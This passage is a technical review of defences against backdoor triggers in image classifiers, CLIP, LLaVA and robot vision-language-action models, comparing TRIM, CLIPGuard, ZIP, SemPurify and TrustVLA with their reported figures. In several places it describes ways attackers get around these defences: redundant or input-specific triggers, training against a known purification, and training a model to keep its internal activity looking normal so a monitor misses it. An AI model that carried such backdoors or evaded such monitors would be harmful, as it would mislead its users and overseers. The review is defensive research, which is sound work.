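1. SAM splits the picture into segments. TRIM first enlarges small pictures to 224 by 224 pixels, then drops tiny segments and merges overlapping ones.
2. TRIM sets aside every segment that covers more than 25% of the picture, since it is probably the main object or the background.
3. It inpaints each remaining segment in a fresh copy of the original picture and asks the classifier for a label.
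4. If the label changes, TRIM marks the segment as suspicious.
5. It inpaints all marked segments together in the original picture, and the classifier labels the result.

In one example, a yellow square makes the classifier label a cassette player as a tench, a kind of fish. TRIM removes the player's door, a computer mouse and a sheet of paper in turn, and the label stays the same. When it removes the yellow square, the label changes to "cassette player".

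### Removing a region instead of reading a heatmap

Februus uses a gradient-based heatmap to estimate which region matters, while TRIM removes a region and checks whether the label changes. If no removal changes the label, TRIM leaves the image unchanged, whereas Februus always cuts something out. Training a network to falsify its heatmap also does not help an attacker against TRIM, because TRIM never uses gradients.

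However, the test can miss redundant triggers. If a sign has two identical stickers and either one activates the backdoor, removing one at a time never changes the label, so TRIM marks neither. A heatmap would probably highlight both. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge this weakness, although attack success was only 3.45% in their CIFAR-10 test with two triggers. In their illustrated two-trigger examples, each trigger has its own target class, so removing the dominant one does change the label.

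A more common problem is that a small part of a clean picture can also determine the label. The 3 on a 30 sign covers much less than a quarter of the picture, and replacing it may well change the label to 80. TRIM would then mark the digit and paint over it. Its only safeguards are the size limit and a record of segments it has already tested, and neither helps with a digit it has not tested before.

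Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy show a stop sign on which TRIM could remove the letters one by one without changing the label. The sign carried a trigger, and the classifier had labelled it "turn left", a label the letters did not support. Accuracy on clean German signs is a better test.

| Trigger the network was trained on | Clean accuracy without TRIM | Clean accuracy with TRIM | Attack success with TRIM |
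|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 97.03% | 95.78% | 3.14% |
| Blended | 96.13% | 89.13% | 6.45% |
| Simulated physical patch | 96.98% | 87.78% | 4.22% |

In the last row, errors on clean signs quadruple from about 3% to 12%.

The memory can make such mistakes worse. For each segment it tests, TRIM stores a list of numbers z from a separate network, together with the verdict. It reuses the verdict for a new segment if

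exp(−γ · ‖z_new − z_old‖²) > 0.9

where γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Once TRIM has classed a digit as a trigger, it may paint over similar digits on later signs without testing them. In a test on photographs, lowering the similarity threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 reduced clean accuracy from 73.1% to 24.9%, probably because wrong verdicts spread to more segments.

SentiNet pastes the suspicious region onto other clean pictures, and this check would settle many of these cases. The defender in TRIM has no clean pictures, but a few dozen are usually easy to collect.

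### How well TRIM works

The table gives averages over five attacks on a ResNet-50. ImageNet-10 consists of photographs from ten easily distinguished classes.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy without TRIM | Clean accuracy with TRIM | Attack success without TRIM | Attack success with TRIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.89% | 85.83% | 97.94% | 3.77% |
| ImageNet-10 | 81.58% | 76.81% | 78.45% | 5.06% |

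The 78.45% is low because one attack on ImageNet-10 succeeded only 10.46% of the time even without a defence. Excluding that attack, TRIM reduced attack success from 95.5% to 4.8%.

One of the five attacks uses a blended trigger, which seems to contradict the earlier finding that cutting and filling cannot remove such triggers. But Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy give a trigger size of 3 by 3 pixels for this comparison. If that size applies to the blended trigger too, the trigger was a faint patch rather than a pattern over the whole picture.

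TRIM also worked on triggers split into several pieces, reducing attack success from 88.21% to 2.03%. Input-specific triggers were the hardest to handle and still succeeded 16.34% of the time. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy explain that these patterns rarely match anything in the memory and are harder to isolate as segments.

The results are harder to judge because the main tables leave out recovered accuracy, the share of triggered pictures that got their true labels back, and because one clean accuracy result is odd. In a test with 7 by 7 pixel triggers, average clean accuracy rose from 83.41% to 85.49% with TRIM, even though the defence can only remove information from clean pictures.

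### Visible artifacts and invisible mistakes

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also measured TRIM's artifact ratio, the share of clean pictures in which it leaves visible flaws. They used two measures of image similarity and inspected the flagged pictures by eye. The ratio grows with the area limit.

| Largest segment TRIM may remove | Artifacts, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Artifacts, ImageNet-10 | Attack success, ImageNet-10 |
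|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the picture | 2.30% | 7.5% | 0.60% | 10.5% |
| 20% | 2.77% | 2.1% | 1.00% | 3.2% |
| 30% | 3.18% | 2.0% | 1.60% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 3.75% | 4.8% | 2.70% | 6.2% |
| No limit | 5.00% | 8.5% | 4.50% | 10.6% |

A low limit presumably misses some triggers. The reason attack success rises again at high limits is less clear. Perhaps TRIM then removes the main object as well, and the classifier's prediction becomes a random guess. With ten classes, about a tenth of such guesses would match the attacker's target.

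At the default limit of 25%, the artifact ratio should be around 3% on CIFAR-10 and between 1% and 1.6% on ImageNet-10. Clean accuracy fell by much more, 6.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on ImageNet-10. If these figures are comparable, at least half of the lost accuracy comes from images with no visible flaw. In those images, the inpainter has painted something convincing that changes the label, which is also a danger with the Februus GAN.

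The gap is clearer in another test on ImageNet-10 photographs, in which Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy varied the "segmentation ratio". This appears to be the same limit, since the number of segments changes in almost the same way. Clean accuracy was 79.1% without TRIM, 78.5% at a ratio of 0.15, 62.0% at 0.35 and 38.2% at 0.50. But the artifact ratio at a limit of 50% was only 2.7%, so a defender who checks the repaired pictures by eye would miss nearly all of this damage.

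### Stable Diffusion or a classical fill

TRIM uses two inpainters. On large photographs it uses Stable Diffusion, a public diffusion model that can fill holes with new content. On small pictures it uses Telea's method, a classical algorithm from 2004 that gives each missing pixel p a weighted average of the known pixels q around it:

x̂(p) = Σ w(p, q) · x(q) / Σ w(p, q)

If one neighbour has brightness 200 and weight 2, and another has brightness 140 and weight 1, the missing pixel gets brightness (400 + 140) / 3 = 180. The method needs no training and cannot generate a new object, but it smears colours across large holes.

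On an RTX 4090 graphics card, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured about 5.87 seconds per fill with Stable Diffusion and 0.02 seconds with Telea's method. At these rates, filling each of the roughly 51 segments in one of their test photographs would take about five minutes with Stable Diffusion and one second with Telea's method. However, they also report only about 7.2 seconds of inpainting for such a photograph, so the 5.87 seconds may cover all the fills for one picture.

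The memory reduces the amount of inpainting over time. After 1,000 images, TRIM had to inpaint only 10% of the segments on CIFAR-10 and 28% on ImageNet-10. But SAM alone takes 0.53 seconds, while the entire Februus process takes at most 0.03 seconds. MobileSAM, a smaller version of SAM, takes 0.022 seconds.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy do not compare the two inpainters' accuracy on the same pictures, so the benefit of diffusion is unknown. It is most likely to be worth the extra time for a large hole that crosses edges or textures the classifier needs, in a system that can wait several seconds, such as a website that checks uploads. For a small sticker on an evenly coloured sign, the average of the surrounding pixels is probably just as good. A defender could also use Telea's method for the trial fills and Stable Diffusion only for the final one. With 51 segments and 5.87 seconds for the Stable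 Diffusion fill, this would take about 7 seconds. However, a smeared trial fill could itself change the label and make TRIM mark a harmless segment.

### CLIPGuard and image embeddings

*Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) applies the same idea to CLIP in an earlier defence called CLIPGuard. CLIP turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a picture's embedding is close to those of captions that describe it. To classify a picture, CLIP picks the closest caption from a list such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". A backdoor moves the embedding of a triggered picture towards that of the attacker's caption.

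CLIPGuard covers the cells of a grid one by one and measures how far the embedding moves each time:

Δ_i = ‖e_i − e_0‖

Here e_0 is the embedding of the original picture and e_i is the embedding with cell i covered. SAM then segments only the cells that shift the embedding a lot when covered. CLIPGuard inpaints each segment and scores the result by how far the embedding moves and how much the match with the top captions drops. CLIPGuard keeps the repair if the score is above a threshold.

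Because the shift in the embedding is a matter of degree, a segment can look suspicious even if removing it does not change the label. This could help when an image has two stickers and either one alone triggers the backdoor. But the defender has to choose thresholds, and at least one of them depends on the dataset. The main object can also look suspicious, since removing the dog from a clean photograph of a dog also moves the embedding and weakens the match with "dog".

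On STL-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, CLIPGuard reduced average attack success across four common attacks from 98.41% to 3.22%, while clean accuracy fell from 90.04% to 83.95%. On the ImageNet subset used for TRIM, attack success fell from 98.07% to 4.18% and clean accuracy from 58.26% to 54.69%. The starting accuracy of 58% is poor for ten easy classes, on which TRIM's ResNet-50 reached about 82%, so the small loss is weak evidence that CLIPGuard would preserve the accuracy of a good model.

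The grid saves a lot of time. In a test with misleading words written on objects, CLIPGuard with an 8 by 8 grid took 0.95 seconds per ImageNet photograph, and 3.14% of attacks succeeded. Segmenting the whole picture took 8.04 seconds, and 5.09% succeeded. A 4 by 4 grid took 0.54 seconds, but 10.87% succeeded.

### Restoring the whole picture with ZIP

TRIM and CLIPGuard fail if they pick the wrong segment. ZIP, which Shi, Du and colleagues introduced in *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification* (2023), avoids this risk by blurring the whole image to destroy the trigger. A diffusion model then restores the lost detail.

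Let A be the blur, which replaces each small block of pixels with its average, and let A† enlarge the result to the original size. Any picture x is then the sum of a coarse part and a detail part:

x = A†Ax + (x − A†Ax)

ZIP takes the coarse part from the blurred picture and uses the diffusion model to generate the detail. At each denoising step, it pulls the coarse part of the picture being generated back towards the blurred one. DiffPure instead starts from a noisy copy of the original.

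The formula also shows that ZIP can't remove a trigger's effect on a block's average brightness. Suppose the four pixels in a block all have brightness 40, and a trigger raises one of them to 240. The average rises to 90. The diffusion model can change the pattern within the block, but ZIP pulls the average towards 90, so a bright smudge remains. The smudge is usually harmless if the trigger is tiny, but if the trigger covers several blocks, their averages show its shape, and the diffusion model may sharpen it again.

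In Shi and colleagues' tests, ZIP reduced average attack success to 5.9% on CIFAR-10, 7.1% on German traffic signs and 8.9% on ImageNet photographs, while clean accuracy fell by 5.4, 0.9 and 3.0 points respectively. Against a blended trigger on CIFAR-10, attack success was 7.75% with ZIP and 99.88% with BDMAE. BDMAE did better against a patch trigger, with attack success of 1.12% compared with 5.53% for ZIP.

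Later tests on CIFAR-10 used patches of different sizes.

| Patch | Tested by | Attack success with ZIP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 pixels | Yu and colleagues | 0.9% |
| 3 × 3 pixels | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 5.6% |
| 6 × 6 pixels | *Lite-BD* | 100% |
| 7 × 7 pixels | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 39.1% |

The networks and settings differ, so the exact order means little, but ZIP clearly has trouble removing larger patches. A stronger blur would remove more of them but lower clean accuracy. In a test with a patch trigger on ImageNet photographs, increasing the blur from blocks of 2 by 2 pixels to 8 by 8 reduced clean accuracy from 84.05% to 72.38%. *BDFirewall* (2025) attributes ZIP's failures to treating every trigger the same way.

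According to *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, SampDetox adds light noise to the whole image, looks for visible triggers, and adds strong noise to those regions before a diffusion model cleans the image. The 6 by 6 patch still succeeded 98.8% of the time, so the search does not help if it misses the trigger.

Attackers who know the treatment can also prepare for it. Shi and colleagues trained a classifier on triggered images already processed with ZIP. The patch attack then succeeded 79.89% of the time when the defender used the same combination of blur and greyscale conversion, but only 18.47% when the defender used blur alone. A defender should therefore keep the treatment secret or vary it.

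### SemPurify describes the picture before blurring it

SemPurify, published by Yu and colleagues in October 2026, also blurs every picture but gives the diffusion model more information for restoring it. Before blurring, a public tagging network extracts a list of tags, such as "church", "tower" and "sky", and a more detailed numerical description. Stable Diffusion then uses both to restore the blurred picture. In one example, a trigger made the classifier label a church as a dog, but the tags still described a church because the tagging network has no backdoor and the trigger has no special effect on it.

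In tests on ImageNet photographs with a patch trigger, tags alone gave a clean accuracy of 68.8%, because they carry little detail. The numerical description raised this to 83.2%. But this description comes from the unblurred picture, so it may carry some of the trigger. When a faint cartoon was blended into each photograph, the attack succeeded 0.3% of the time with tags alone and 7.0% of the time with the numerical description alone.

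The next table compares three defences on German traffic signs in Yu and colleagues' tests. The last row is an average over five attacks, and the other rows give recovered accuracy.

| | BDMAE | ZIP | SemPurify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of 2 × 2 pixels | 97.7% | 88.3% | 92.8% |
| Blended noise | 55.0% | 66.6% | 84.6% |
| Blended cartoon | 1.8% | 68.3% | 81.0% |
| Warping | 77.2% | 63.4% | 77.5% |
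| Clean accuracy | 97.3% | 81.3% | 90.8% |

For a small patch, repairing only the suspicious region is better. SemPurify is the best choice if the trigger could be anything, but it lowers clean accuracy on traffic signs by 7.3 points, compared with an average of only 3.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 on ImageNet photographs. General tags probably don't give the restorer enough information to distinguish a blurred 30 from a blurred 80.

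SemPurify took 0.51 seconds per photograph on an Nvidia A100 graphics card, compared with 1.04 for ZIP, 0.21 for BDMAE and 12.2 for SampDetox. It needed 5.8 gigabytes of graphics memory, nearly four times as much as ZIP.

### Models that describe pictures and control robots

In *BadToken*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested ZIP on LLaVA, the question-answering model on which BDMAE had trouble. One of their backdoors replaces a word in the answer, such as "dog" with "cat", and another appends a web address. After ZIP, a small logo still triggered the first backdoor 22% of the time and the second 35% of the time. A patch triggered them 66% and 100% of the time, respectively. Free-text answers also make it harder to repair an image by trial removal, because many harmless changes to a picture alter the wording of the answer.

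*TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by monitoring the model's internal activity instead of its output. It protects models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The paper describes Februus and similar defences as the closest in spirit to its own.

TrustVLA computes a risk score from how the model's uncertainty is spread across the picture and the layers of the network. The defender sets the alarm threshold using clean runs alone. If the score exceeds the threshold, TrustVLA uses the model's attention to propose small regions, covering at most about 6% of the picture, and masks them one at a time. It accepts a region only if masking it brings the score back to normal, and then inpaints it. If no region passes, TrustVLA reports a failure instead of choosing one anyway.

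TrustVLA adds a check before the repair and a way to refuse, both of which Februus lacks. Like Februus, it needs access to the model's internals. In simulated tasks with one attack, the trigger reduced the robot's success rate to zero, and TrustVLA restored it to between 84.0% and 97.6%. It raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean runs, so it repainted no clean images.

Fu and colleagues also tested TrustVLA on a real robot arm, with a purple wooden block on the table as the trigger. In a task with toy strawberries, the backdoored model succeeded in 17 of 30 attempts without the block, 1 of 30 with it, and 15 of 30 with both the block and TrustVLA. In a task with coloured blocks, the corresponding figures were 28, 1 and 24. Thirty attempts is a small sample, but the test used a physical trigger and a real camera, and Februus was never tested that way.

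Fu and colleagues do not claim that TrustVLA protects against attackers who train the model to keep its internal activity looking normal. In a small test of such training, TrustVLA still detected all 100 triggered runs, but a more determined attacker might evade detection.
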